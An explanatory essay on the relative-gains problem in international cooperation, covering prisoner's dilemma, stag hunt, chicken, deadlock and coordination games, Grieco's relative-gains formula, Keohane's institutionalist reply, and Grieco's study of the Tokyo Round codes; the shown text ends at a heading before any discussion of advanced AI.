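# Relative gains and international cooperation: the theory, the evidence and the case of advanced AI

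## What relative gains are, and the games used to study them

In international relations theory, the relative-gains problem is that a government may refuse an agreement that would leave every party better off, because a rival would gain more from it. Political scientists argued over how often this happens, and why, mostly between 1984 and 1998. Their arguments have since reappeared in debates about trade wars and the race to build advanced AI.

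The problem arises in a small deal between two states, A and B, that each hold 10 units of wealth. The deal would give A 2 more units and B 4 more. If A signs, A ends with 12 and B with 14. If A refuses, both stay at 10.

A's absolute gain is what A receives from the agreement, whatever B receives, which here is 2. A's relative gain is A's gain minus B's, which is 2 minus 4, or −2. A government that counts only absolute gains signs, because 12 is more than 10, while one that counts only relative gains refuses, because it is now level with B and would end up 2 behind. Most governments presumably care about both, so whether they sign depends on how much weight they give the gap. The political scientist Joseph Grieco later expressed this weight as a coefficient, k.

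Comparing two sides' wealth by difference can give a different answer from comparing it by ratio. Suppose A had started with 10 units and B with 30. The same deal would widen the gap from 20 units to 22, but it would also raise A's share of their combined wealth from 25 per cent to about 26. Whether A's position relative to B has worsened or improved depends on what the wealth is for. Grieco's formula uses the difference.

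Gains also have to be measured from a starting point. Steven Miller (2024), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, uses the example of the 1993 border agreement between China and India, which reaffirmed a line that China had largely imposed after the fighting of 1962. Neither side lost anything compared with the day before signature, but compared with what India wanted, India lost and China kept what it had. Miller treats any goodwill that followed as a separate benefit and concludes that the division of a good is always relative. That is hard to deny for a strip of land. The deal between A and B differs because it creates 6 units that neither state would otherwise have, though each of those units that goes to B is still one that A does not get.

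### Why anarchy might make states compare

In this literature, "anarchy" means that no authority above states can enforce their agreements. A company whose supplier breaks a contract can go to court, but a state whose treaty partner cheats has to look after itself.

Kenneth Waltz built *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the founding text of neorealism, on this condition. John Mearsheimer, in *Reckless States and Realism*, reduces Waltz's theory to two assumptions, that states are the main actors in a system with no higher authority and that their primary motive is to survive. From these Waltz deduced that states care greatly about their position in the balance of power. Roughly, the reasoning is that nobody will rescue a state under attack, so it must rely on its own strength. How safe that strength makes it depends on how strong its potential attackers are. Trade or a treaty can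 make a partner stronger, and the partner cannot give a binding promise about how it will use the extra strength. Waltz argued that insecure states must therefore ask "Who will gain more?" and not merely whether both will gain. In his example, a gain is split two to one, as in the deal above, and the favoured state might use its larger share to damage or destroy the other.

Each step depends on the one before it. If B could not turn its 4 units into a threat, A's insecurity would give it no reason to refuse. Anarchy is also constant, so it cannot by itself explain why states cooperate in some cases and fight in others. Kenneth Oye started from this puzzle in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985). Arms races and arms control, trade wars and tariff truces have all happened without a world government. He and many others in the 1980s looked for the answer in what the parties in each case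 stood to win or lose, and modelled those stakes as a game.

### Five games

In the simplest version, two states each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. A state receives T (the temptation) if it defects while the other cooperates, R (the reward) if both cooperate, P (the punishment) if both defect, and S (the sucker's payoff) if it cooperates while the other defects. Different rankings of these payoffs make different games. Oye set two conditions for a game in which states need to cooperate deliberately. They must prefer R to P, so that there is something to gain together, and T to S, so that self-interest does not produce the gain automatically.

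In some of these games, the ranking of payoffs alone determines a state's best choice in a single round. In others, the size of the differences between payoffs also matters, because a state unsure of the other's choice has to weigh what it might win against what it might lose. These differences also matter when the states expect to play again or when one cares about the other's payoff. In each matrix below, A's payoff comes first and B's second.

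The prisoner's dilemma ranks the payoffs T, R, P, S. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A does better by defecting (5 against 3). If B defects, A again does better by defecting (1 against 0). B reasons the same way, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Arms limitation is the standard international example. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) recounts that the political scientist Arthur Stein saw the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union this way. On his view, each side would most like to build while the other holds back, but both prefer mutual limits to an open race. Scholars have applied the same matrix to tariffs, competitive devaluation and the sharing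 of military costs within alliances.

In the stag hunt, joint cooperation is the best outcome for each side and cooperating alone is the worst. With T = 3, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 0:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The stag hunt takes its name from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them keep their posts, though any one of them can leave to chase a rabbit. Neither player wants to exploit the other, but each may defect if it doubts that the other will cooperate. If A thinks B will cooperate with probability p, cooperating brings A 4p on average and defecting brings 2 + p, so A should cooperate only if p is above two thirds. Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gave disarmament as the international counterpart. Every state may like a disarmed world best, but none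 wants to be the only one without weapons.

That threshold depends heavily on how bad S is. If S falls from 0 to −4, A needs to be more than six sevenths sure that B will cooperate. Jervis found a disagreement about how bad S was in the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme believed the country had enough margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviets got the weapon first. The two camps could have agreed on how likely the Soviets were to build it and still recommended opposite policies.

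Governments do sometimes rank outcomes in this way, and Jervis reproduces a British army memorandum of 1903 that comes close to a payoff matrix. In it, W. G. Nicholson considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain alone built one, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost. If Russia alone built one, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and the money would be wasted. Nicholson favoured building, but he never mentioned the case in which neither side built, and Jervis notes that this omission strongly biased the analysis. If neither had built, Britain would have been as secure as before and saved its money, so R beats P. Whether R also beats T depends on whether the defensive advantage was worth the price of the railway. If it was, Britain faced a prisoner's dilemma.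 If it was not, Britain faced a stag hunt, and a believable Russian promise not to build would have made not building Britain's best choice too.

Chicken moves the worst outcome. Two drivers race towards each other, and the one who swerves loses face, but if neither swerves both crash. With T = 4, R = 3, S = 2 and P = 1:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
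| A defects | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

A now does best by yielding if B will stand firm and standing firm if B will yield. With these numbers, A does better on average by standing firm whenever it thinks B is more likely than not to yield, which gives each side a reason to look reckless. The usual illustration is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Washington and Moscow each wanted the other to retreat, and both feared nuclear war above everything else. The Soviet Union withdrew its missiles, and at the time it looked as though only one side had yielded. But the United States had pledged not to invade Cuba and had privately agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey, so the result was closer to the cell where both yield.

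Deadlock is a game in which at least one side prefers joint defection to joint cooperation. Exchanging the values of R and P in the prisoner's dilemma produces a symmetric case, with T = 5, P = 3, R = 1 and S = 0:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 1, 1 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

In a deadlock, both states defect and neither regrets it. Oye's example is a United States and a Soviet Union that both prefer an arms race to arms control. A treaty cannot help them, because they have no common interest for it to secure. From outside, a deadlock looks like a failed prisoner's dilemma, because in both cases two states are not cooperating. Harrison Wagner (1983), in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, argued that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of international conflict. Oye concluded that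 an analyst who sees conflict should suspect deadlock before asking why a common interest went unrealised. The opening deal can become a deadlock too. Both states would be richer if they signed, but if A minds B's lead enough to prefer 10 each, A does not want the agreement on those terms.

The last game needs different labels, because neither side has any wish to cheat. A and B must each choose one of two technical standards, and a standard is worth something only if both adopt it. A's industry would do better under the first and B's under the second:

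| | B adopts standard 1 | B adopts standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts standard 1 | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A adopts standard 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 4 |

This is a coordination game with unequal payoffs, which game theorists call the Battle of the Sexes. Once both have settled on a standard, neither gains by abandoning it unilaterally, so the agreement needs no outside enforcement. The dispute comes beforehand, over which standard to choose. Duncan Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that problems of this kind have very different properties from the prisoner's dilemma, and Stein counted conventions on radio and air traffic among them. Stephen Krasner, who studied global communications, argued in 1991 that such conflicts are more common in world politics than problems of cheating.

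The bottom right cell is the opening deal, which gives 2 to A and 4 to B. The top left cell gives 4 to A and 2 to B. If A turns down the opening deal, it may fear B's lead or may simply be holding out for the other standard, and the refusal alone is not enough to tell which.

### Who disputed what, 1984 to 1998

Robert Keohane, in *After Hegemony* (1984), contended that states can cooperate even without a dominant power to organise them, and that international regimes (standing rules and institutions) make it easier. The following year, Oye's introduction to a collection of essays developed the point with games, especially the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the prospect of retaliation can deter cheating. Those who took this line became known as neoliberal institutionalists. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, answered that they had misread the realists, because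 anarchy makes states fear a partner's larger gain as well as cheating. In 1991 Snidal and Robert Powell each published a formal model. Snidal's implied that the concern for relative gains weakens as the number of states grows, and Powell's traced it to the constraints that states face, especially the cost of using force. Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993) then debated the question in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*. Fearon (1998) proposed that nearly every attempt at cooperation begins as a bargain over terms and only afterwards becomes a problem of enforcement. He thought that the habit of asking which simple matrix game fits a case had obscured this.

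Part of the disagreement was over how often governments really turn down profitable agreements because a rival would profit more, a factual question that historical cases and surveys can help answer. The rest was about what a model should assume. In the 1993 exchange, Grieco complained that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument instead of confronting it. He found Powell's model constructive but thought it left out other sources of sensitivity to relative gains. Fearon later observed that cooperation theory gave no guidance on how to assign preferences, so scholars spent most of their effort arguing about which payoffs were right.

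Emerson Niou and Peter Ordeshook (1994), in *'Less Filling, Tastes Great'*, argued that the goals theorists attribute to states are by-products of other things, and that different specifications of those goals may only redescribe the same strategic environment. They have a point about any single decision, because an A that dislikes B's wealth for its own sake and an A that fears what B might do with it will both refuse to sign. But if A has a secure defence that B's extra units cannot overcome, the fearful A will sign and the other will still refuse.

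## The institutionalist case: cheating is the main obstacle

Keohane adopted the realists' assumption that states are rational egoists, meaning that each judges outcomes only by its own welfare. Such a state neither resents a partner's wealth nor fears what the partner might do with it, so it would sign the opening deal. If it still doesn't get its 2 units, the obstacle must be something other than B's larger share. Institutionalists mainly suspected cheating. Both sides want the agreement, but neither can be sure that the other will keep it.

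Keohane chose this assumption to show, without crediting governments with any idealism, that the realists' pessimism did not follow from their own premises. In the same book he granted that governments may want "positional goods" such as high status, and may then resist a deal that helps others more than themselves. But he expected plenty of discord even without such motives. Freer trade can enrich a country and still hurt some of its industries, and a government that shields those industries usually pushes the cost of adjustment onto other countries.

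### Playing the same game again

In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, both sides defect because nothing A does can affect how B treats it later. Governments that negotiate over trade, money or arms expect to meet again, so a state that cheats now may be punished later. One way to punish cheating is a trigger strategy, in which a state cooperates until the other side defects, then defects in every round after that.

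Suppose B follows this strategy. Whether A should cheat depends on A's discount factor, δ, which is how much the next round counts for A compared with the present one, on a scale from 0 to 1. If δ is 0.9, a unit in the next round is worth 0.9 of a unit now, and a unit in the round after that is worth 0.81. With the earlier payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1), A can cooperate for ever and receive 3 in each round, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. Or it can cheat, receive 5 now and then 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). In general, A does at least as well by cooperating when

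R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

For these payoffs the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. The numerator is what A gains in the round in which it cheats, and the denominator is that gain plus what A loses in each later round. Cooperation is therefore harder to sustain when the temptation is large or when joint defection is not much worse than joint cooperation. If P were 2, the threshold would rise to two thirds. S doesn't affect the threshold because the cheater never receives it. The calculation assumes that A cares only about its own payoff. If A also minds B's gains, the payoffs change, and so does the threshold.

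The discount factor combines a state's patience with the chance that the relationship will continue. If A values next year's gains at 90 per cent of this year's, and sees a one in five chance that a war or a change of government will end its dealings with B before then, its discount factor is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod made the repeated game famous with *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). He invited people to submit computer programs that would play it against one another, using the same payoffs as here. A program called tit for tat, which the game theorist Anatol Rapoport had entered, came first in both of the tournaments that Axelrod ran. It cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies whatever the other player did last. It is more forgiving than the trigger strategy, because a partner that returns to cooperation gets cooperation back, and a patient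 cheater can exploit this. A can cheat, cooperate for one round while tit for tat punishes it, and then cheat again, receiving 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. The totals are:

| δ | Cooperate always | Cheat now and ever after | Cheat every other round, against tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.7 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| 0.9 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 26.3 |

Against tit for tat, then, A needs a discount factor of at least two thirds before steady cooperation pays best.

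Tit for tat can never outscore its partner in a match. It won because Axelrod ranked programs by their total points across all matches, not by matches won. His scoring therefore assumed that players want absolute gains, and he advised players not to be envious. He did treat the payoffs as already including each player's regard for the other, so his framework can include an envious state. But a treaty that gives each side 3 points would not be worth 3 to that state, so the tournament results may not apply to it.

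Repetition also sustains cooperation only if the players do not know which round is the last, as Axelrod (2000) points out. If A and B both know that round ten is the last, neither can punish a defection in it, so both defect. Because they will defect in round ten whatever happens in round nine, the threat of punishment cannot deter defection in round nine either, and the same reasoning runs back to the first round. Keohane doubted that real players think like this, citing Russell Hardin's argument that rational players would not go through such contorted calculations only to defeat themselves. A second limit is harder to dismiss. If A expects B always to defect, A's best reply is always to defect too, however high the discount factor. Repeated play makes cooperation possible, but two states can remain in mutual defection that both regret.

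Oye looked for ways to lengthen the "shadow of the future", meaning the influence of later rounds on present choices. One is to divide a large exchange into instalments. Two states that would not risk scrapping 1,000 missiles in one step might scrap 100 a year, because cheating in any one year gains little and forfeits the rest of the deal. Retaliation requires a state to detect its partner's cheating and be able to respond. Axelrod and Keohane (1985), in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, argued that whether reciprocity works depends on how issues connect and on the institutions within which states negotiate.

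### What institutions add

The thresholds above apply only if a state learns of cheating in the round in which it happens. If B needs two rounds to notice, A collects 5 twice before the punishment starts, and the condition under the trigger strategy becomes δ² ≥ 0.5, so A's discount factor must be at least 0.71. If B needs five rounds, it must be at least 0.87. A treaty between two fairly patient governments can therefore fail because neither can quickly see what the other is doing. An inspectorate could prevent this by detecting cheating sooner, even if it had no power to punish.

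Keohane thought the most important function of international regimes was to provide information. He borrowed an example from the economist George Akerlof. A buyer who cannot tell a good used car from a bad one will not pay full price for a good one, so its owner keeps it, and a sale that would have suited both never happens. A government that cannot prove it means to keep its word is in the same position as that owner. Keohane concluded, surprisingly, that leaky governments have an advantage in making agreements. Their partners hear a confusing range of voices but can judge how deep the support for a commitment goes, whereas a closed government has to ask for trust.

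Institutions also make bargains easier to reach. The economist Ronald Coase argued that people can often settle a conflict by bargaining, whichever side the law favours. In Keohane's illustration, soot from a paint factory dirties the washing at a laundry. The factory could stop the soot for $10,000, and the laundry could dry its washing indoors for $20,000. Even if the factory has every right to pollute, the laundry can pay it something between those sums to stop, and both gain. Coase's result requires clear rules of liability, perfect information and costless bargaining. World politics has none of these, so Keohane inverted the theorem and explained institutions as attempts to supply some of what is missing. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that governed post-war trade, gave governments a forum and a set of principles, so they did not have to start afresh with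 every tariff.

Any payment between $10,000 and $20,000 is enough to get the soot removed, and the exact amount only determines how the two sides split the $10,000 saved. That split hardly matters for Coase's purposes, but the whole relative-gains dispute is about it.

Linking issues can sustain an agreement that would fail on its own. Keohane imagined a GATT member whose manufacturers of nuts and bolts demand import quotas. Taken alone, the quotas might benefit the country, but breaking the rules would make it harder to open foreign markets for its semiconductors. Suppose, for illustration, that the payoffs T, R and P are 6, 4 and 3 for nuts and bolts and 5, 4 and 1 for semiconductors. Cooperation then requires a discount factor of at least two thirds on the first issue and one quarter on the second, so a government with a discount factor of 0.5 would cheat on nuts and bolts and cooperate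 on semiconductors. If its partners will punish any breach on both issues, the combined payoffs are 11, 8 and 4, the threshold is 3/7, or about 0.43, and the government keeps both agreements. Linking works here because the semiconductor agreement would hold even at a discount factor well below 0.5. It would not help if the two issues had identical payoffs, because a government that would cheat on each alone would cheat on both together.

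Keohane thought governments kept to the rules more out of concern for their reputations than from fear of retaliation or of setting a bad precedent. By the time he wrote, governments had used GATT's provisions for retaliation only once, and then ineffectively. Retaliation also harms the state that carries it out, and each victim of a small breach would rather leave it to another. A rule-breaker suffers only a fraction of the harm done by a bad precedent, but it suffers all the harm of a bad reputation, through worse terms or fewer agreements.

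Keohane's evidence for this was suggestive at best. American governments that wanted to protect manufacturers in the 1970s mostly persuaded foreign countries to limit their own exports. Import quotas would have avoided long negotiations and kept more of the profit at home, but GATT restricted them. Keohane took the use of export limits as a sign that the rules had some force. But export limits also gave those governments much of the protection they wanted without openly breaking a rule.

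### The reply on relative gains

None of these devices helps if A wants the deal kept but dislikes its terms. Keohane returned to the subject in a chapter of *Neorealism and Neoliberalism* (1993), David Baldwin's edited collection on the debate. Keohane and Martin (1995) replied in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* to Mearsheimer's argument that institutions have minimal influence on what states do. They said the major lesson of the dispute was that the importance of relative gains varies greatly with conditions such as the number of major states and whether military advantage lies with attack or defence. For this they cited Baldwin's book, including the chapters by Keohane, Grieco, Snidal and Powell. They thought it a waste to keep arguing about whether relative gains matter instead of studying when they do.

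Mearsheimer was closer to this position than his language suggested. He wrote that states considering cooperation must be motivated primarily by relative gains. But as Keohane and Martin pointed out, he also accepted that this might not hold when the threat of aggressive war is low, for instance when each side's nuclear forces could survive a first strike.

Keohane and Martin made a concession too. They denied that institutionalists cared only about cheating, but admitted that the early work had underemphasised conflicts over distribution. In a case like the choice between the two technical standards, they argued, an institution can make one solution stand out so that everyone settles on it. (Fearon later made this kind of bargaining central to his own account.) They added that an institution can publish information about who is gaining, such as each alliance member's military spending, and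 so assure states that the gains even out over time.

This last argument works only when the gains do even out. In the opening deal, perfect monitoring would show that B is getting 4 units and A only 2, which is why A refused. A transfer might change A's mind. If B gave up 1 unit to A on some other issue, each would gain 3. Institutionalists have a better answer here than monitoring, because Keohane had already argued in 1984 that grouping issues together makes such side-payments easier to arrange, though B must still be willing to make them.

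Keohane and Martin also made the larger claim that institutionalist theory, by specifying when institutions can work, shows when realist propositions hold, and in that sense "claims to subsume realism". There is a formal case for this, because a model in which states put some weight on a rival's payoff contains Keohane's model as the special case in which the weight is zero. But a realist could equally claim to subsume institutionalism, and the 1984 theory gives no way to work out when the weight would be large. The conditions they listed come from models by Snidal and Powell, who had included relative gains from the start. Keohane and Martin's reply looks to me like a concession on the original point that cheating is the main obstacle. They replaced it with the broader claim that institutions help with both cheating and distribution.

 

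That broader claim is harder to test. Keohane and Martin criticised realists for making sweeping statements and adding the exceptions afterwards. But they also wrote that finding a weak institution hardly refutes their own theory, because they had never said that institutions always matter. Unless someone states beforehand where institutions should be strong, evidence cannot refute either side.

The research they cited does show institutions changing behaviour. Ronald Mitchell found that new rules on the kinds of tanks ships could use sharply reduced deliberate discharges of oil at sea. Lisa Martin, in her earlier book, found that states cooperate more on economic sanctions when an international organisation takes part. Because that correlation might have other causes, she also examined individual cases, including the European Community's sanctions against Argentina during the Falklands War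 of 1982. Members had some fear that others would profit from trade with Argentina while they held back. But the institution mattered mainly because the sanctions were linked to a separate dispute over contributions to the Community's budget. Britain got less help from outside the Community and the Commonwealth. The United States delayed its support until after fighting had broken out, and Japan then took only minor steps.

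In the Falklands case, then, the Community did more by widening the bargain than by catching cheats. The members were also friendly states, with little reason to worry that another member would use its share of the gains to threaten them militarily, which is the worry behind the realist objection.

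## Grieco's case: states refuse deals that favour a rival

In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, Grieco argued that every state watches what even its friendly partners gain, because their intentions may change. He quoted Waltz, who had written that cooperation can fail without bad intentions on either side, because each is uncertain what the other will want later.

Grieco traced the disagreement to two meanings of anarchy. For institutionalists, it meant that nobody enforces promises between states. For realists, it also meant that nobody protects a state from attack, so a state may have reason to fear even a partner that keeps every promise, if their cooperation makes the partner much stronger.

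Cooperation therefore faces two obstacles, cheating and unequal gains. Grieco expected that if a state foresaw its partner gaining more, it would refuse the deal, leave it later, or stay in but sharply limit its commitment. Observers can easily mistake this limited commitment for ordinary foot-dragging, which makes the evidence Grieco later collected harder to interpret.

### The formula

Grieco expressed the idea as U = V − k(W − V). V is the state's gain from the agreement, W is its partner's gain, and k is the state's sensitivity to the gap between them. U is what the agreement is worth to the state after it accounts for that gap. In the opening deal, V is 2 and W is 4, so U = 2 − 2k. If k is 0, A values the deal at 2, as Keohane assumed. If k is 0.5, the deal is worth 1 to A, and if k is 2, it is worth −2 and A refuses.

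A little algebra shows how lopsided a deal A will tolerate. U is positive as long as W is less than (1 + 1/k) times V, which gives these limits:

| k | A refuses if B gains more than |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 times A's gain |
| 0.2 | 6 times A's gain |
| 0.5 | 3 times A's gain |
| 1 | 2 times A's gain |
| 2 | 1.5 times A's gain |
| 5 | 1.2 times A's gain |

A therefore turns down the two-to-one split that worried Waltz only if k is above 1. (Dividing the formula by 1 + k expresses the same preference as a weight r = k/(1 + k) on B's payoff, so k = 1 corresponds to r = 1/2.) In a second 1988 article, Grieco put this utility into the prisoner's dilemma. If k or the gap is large enough, a state ranks joint defection above joint cooperation, and the game becomes what he called an amended deadlock.

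Grieco expected k to be higher towards an old adversary than towards an old ally, and higher in security than in economic matters. He also expected it to be higher for a state whose relative power is declining, and when the partner can easily turn its gains into power. A partner's profits from machine tools would presumably worry a government more than profits from wine. Grieco compared k with the "defence coefficient" in Lewis Richardson's model of arms races, which measures how strongly one state feels it must match another's weapons. He insisted that k never falls to zero, even between allies, whereas Charles Lipson, an institutionalist, expected states to be sensitive to relative gains only in security relationships.

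This list shows which factors raise or lower k but not by how much, and the factors can conflict. An old ally in relative decline, for example, has one reason for a low k and another for a high one, and Grieco gave no rule for combining them. An analyst who already knows that a state refused a deal can usually find something on the list to explain it. To test the theory, an analyst has to estimate k before looking at what the state did.

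Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, found that the formula also conflicts with Grieco's stated rule that a state will decline a deal if it expects its partner to gain relatively more. In his example, a state expects to gain 25 units and its partner expects to gain 60. If k is 0.7, U is 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5, so the state signs despite the gap. Lieshout treated this as a defect in the formula, but it seems better to keep the formula and drop the rule. One state gains less in any unequal deal, so if both followed the rule, they would sign only deals that split the gains exactly equally.

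Lieshout's other objection was that Grieco ignored what happens if there is no deal. A state may resent an ally that profits more from their alliance, but it will still join if the alternative is conquest by a third state. The formula can handle this if A compares signing with refusing rather than with zero. If A would lose all 10 of its units by refusing the opening deal and B would lose nothing, signing is worth 2 − 2k to A and refusing is worth −10 − 10k, so A signs however large k is.

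### Fear of falling behind, or a wish to lead

Grieco argued that all states fear that others will pull ahead, and he called them "defensive positionalists" for that reason. Other scholars had read realism as emphasising ambition instead. Oran Young thought that realists saw states as "status maximizers", each seeking the highest possible rank. Joanne Gowa suggested that a state might be a "negative altruist", which benefits when the gap between its own payoff and another's widens in its favour. Grieco accepted that some states are like this, but did not think all were.

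His formula does not match the word "defensive". The term k(W − V) lowers a state's utility when its partner gains more, but raises it by the same amount per unit when the state itself gains more. Suppose A can choose between a deal that gives both sides 4 units and one that gives A 3 units and B nothing. The first is worth 4 to A and the second is worth 3 + 3k. With k at 0.5, A prefers the second and gives up a unit to deny B 4. On the same formula, A would start a trade war in which it lost 1 unit and B lost 4, because −1 + 3 × 0.5 is positive. Neither choice is defensive if A and B began level.

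A formula that fits the word would subtract k(W − V) only when W is larger than V, and otherwise leave U equal to V. A would then choose the equal deal and avoid the trade war. The two formulas give the same result whenever B gains more, so evidence of states refusing such deals can't show which one describes governments better. Evidence that a state gave up some of its own gains to widen a lead it already had would support Grieco's formula and count against his word.

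The original formula still has some justification. A government that is unsure how fast its partner will grow may value a lead as a margin for error. One that already trails has a defensive reason to want the larger gain, because that is how it catches up. The formula includes only what each side gains from the deal, not where the two stood before. Grieco also wrote that losses from an unfavourable gap were the more important effect. Expressing that would have required two coefficients, a large one for falling behind and a small one for moving ahead.

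### The test: the Tokyo Round codes

In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, Grieco proposed a crucial experiment, which looks for a theory's effects where they are least likely to appear. For relative gains, that meant economic relations among rich, friendly countries. He added that an equally hard test of institutionalism would be to study relations between rich and poor countries or, better still, military relations between East and West.

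Grieco carried out his half of this programme in *Cooperation among nations* (1990). The book covers the agreements on non-tariff barriers, known as codes, that came out of the Tokyo Round, the GATT negotiations of 1973 to 1979. As tariffs fell, governments were protecting their industries in other ways, such as product rules and subsidies, and the codes were meant to restrain them. Grey, in *The GATT "Codes" on "Non-Tariff Measures"*, noted that the main industrialised countries were the ones applying the codes. Grieco examined the years 1980 to 1987, looking separately at whether governments obeyed the rules and settled disputes, and at whether they managed to develop the rules further.

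An unsigned set of study notes, Knowt's *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*, summarises his ratings. They treat the two halves of the subsidies code separately:

| Code | What it dealt with | Effectiveness | Community's view of its gains relative to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs valuation | How officials value imports before charging duty | High | Satisfied |
| Import licensing | Permits to import | High | Not given |
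| Countervailing duties | Duties that offset foreign subsidies | High | Satisfied |
| Anti-dumping | Duties on goods sold abroad too cheaply | Intermediate | Satisfied |
| Technical barriers | Product standards and testing | Intermediate | Thought the United States would gain more |
| Government procurement | Access to public contracts | Intermediate | Thought the United States would gain more |
| Subsidies | Limits on subsidies themselves | Low | Thought the United States would gain more |

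The pattern fits Grieco's argument well. Washington and the European Community worked together where the Community was content with its share and clashed where it was not. Anti-dumping is only an apparent exception, because the obstacle there was other countries. Basic-price systems allow an importing country to act against goods sold below a benchmark price. Canada, Australia and Argentina blocked a proposal to close a loophole in the rules on these systems. They preferred weak rules for everybody to a change that would have let the Americans and the Community keep the systems they had while stopping anyone else from creating one.

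In the dispute over technical barriers, the two sides disagreed about whether the code covered how products were made as well as the products themselves, and about accepting each other's test results. The Community argued for a narrow reading. According to Knowt, the Community believed the code favoured the American system, in which federal and private bodies share the work of setting standards, over Europe's more centralised, government-run systems. The likely reason is that the code bound central governments more tightly than private bodies, so it would have opened more of Europe's systems than of America's.

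One of the two quarrels over government procurement was about value-added tax, which the Community refused to count when deciding whether a contract was large enough for the code to apply. Suppose the code covers contracts above 150,000, and a ministry is about to spend 140,000 before tax. If the tax counted, a rate of 20 per cent would bring the total to 168,000 and the ministry would have to admit foreign bidders, but a rate of 5 per cent would bring it to only 147,000 and it would not. Counting the tax would have opened more contracts in high-tax member states than in low-tax ones. This is a worry about relative burdens among the Community's own members, and it need not involve American gains.

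The Community also resisted extending the code to state-owned enterprises. It had many more of them than the United States, so American firms would have gained a large new market and European firms a small one. This resistance comes closest to what Grieco was looking for. But a government that cared only about its own exports, and had no fear of American power, might also refuse in order to get something better in return.

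The code failed worst on subsidies, but that failure is weaker evidence for Grieco's argument than it appears. The Community blocked transparency and limits on farm support because it thought that American gains would come directly out of European producers' incomes and export earnings. A state that cared only about its own gains, as Keohane assumes states do, would also have blocked rules that it expected to leave it worse off.

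### Could the fear of cheating explain it?

Grieco tested the codes against four conditions that institutionalists thought favourable to cooperation: frequent meetings, few members, advanced democracies as partners, and gains for the states involved. The committees on subsidies and procurement met most often but were among the least effective. The procurement code had the fewest members but only mixed success. The subsidies code failed, although it had as many advanced democracies as the customs valuation code. Grieco also found that the Community received more information and contracts than it gave under the standards and procurement codes, yet resisted going further.

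His point about meetings is the least convincing, since committees may meet often because their members are quarrelling. The number of meetings is also weak evidence about the discount factor, which depends on how much governments value the future. The comparison of memberships is stronger. Two codes with equally many advanced democracies produced opposite results, so the type of government cannot explain the difference.

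The Community's profits are a problem for Grieco as well. If it was already receiving more contracts than it gave, the gap so far was arguably in its favour, so his explanation has to depend on what it expected from a wider code. Its opposition to transparency is also ambiguous. The opposition supports Grieco because a government that feared American cheating should have welcomed more information about subsidies, but it also supports the institutionalists because a government that planned to break the rules itself would have opposed transparency.

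The case was supposed to be a hard one for realism, so it is impressive evidence if fear of a partner's gains drove the Community. But the friendlier the partners, the harder it is to believe that survival was at stake. Grieco's own list implies a low k for long-standing allies negotiating over trade. If k was 0.2, the Community would have rejected an extension of a code only if the United States stood to gain more than six times as much. The gap might have been that large for state-owned enterprises, but it is harder to explain a general dislike of the standards code this way. Governments also protect industries with voters and lobbyists, whatever rivals gain. Grieco had no measure of k independent of the Community's behaviour, so he could not separate this motive from fear of American gains.

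The European Community stayed in the codes but restricted its commitment, the mildest of the three reactions Grieco had described. At most, the Tokyo Round shows that concern for relative gains limited how deeply allies cooperated. It gives no estimate of how often such concern prevents agreements between rivals.

### Balancing the gains

Grieco also cited cases that concern whole agreements. Studies he relied on concluded that Europe's Economic and Monetary Union broke down between 1972 and 1976 because Britain, France, Ireland and Italy believed they carried too much of the burden while West Germany gained too much. The governments that set up its successor, the European Monetary System, tried to balance gains and losses better, and special subsidies helped to bring in Italy and Ireland. Norway had opposed Scandinavian trade cooperation for years because it doubted that it would get a satisfactory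 share of the gains relative to Sweden. It became more willing to join in the late 1960s, partly because Sweden offered most of the money for a development bank that would support Norwegian industry.

These examples show that the division of gains matters to governments that are in no danger of attacking one another, but they are less useful for explaining why. Italy might have lost outright without the subsidies, in which case the subsidies simply made membership worthwhile. The examples also suggest that side-payments, which Keohane had recommended, can overcome the obstacle Grieco identified. Grieco agreed that side-payments help, but he disagreed with Axelrod and Keohane about the design of agreements. They wanted to tie the present to the future, while he thought states would join more readily if they could renegotiate or leave when the gains became too unequal.

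His formula only partly supports this advice. If the opening deal is repeated ten times, A gains 20 units and B gains 40, and U is 20 − 20k. A still refuses only if k is above 1, so lengthening the agreement doesn't change A's decision. Length matters only if the gap grows faster than A's own gains, or if B can use an early lead to force worse terms on A later.

### Mearsheimer's stronger version

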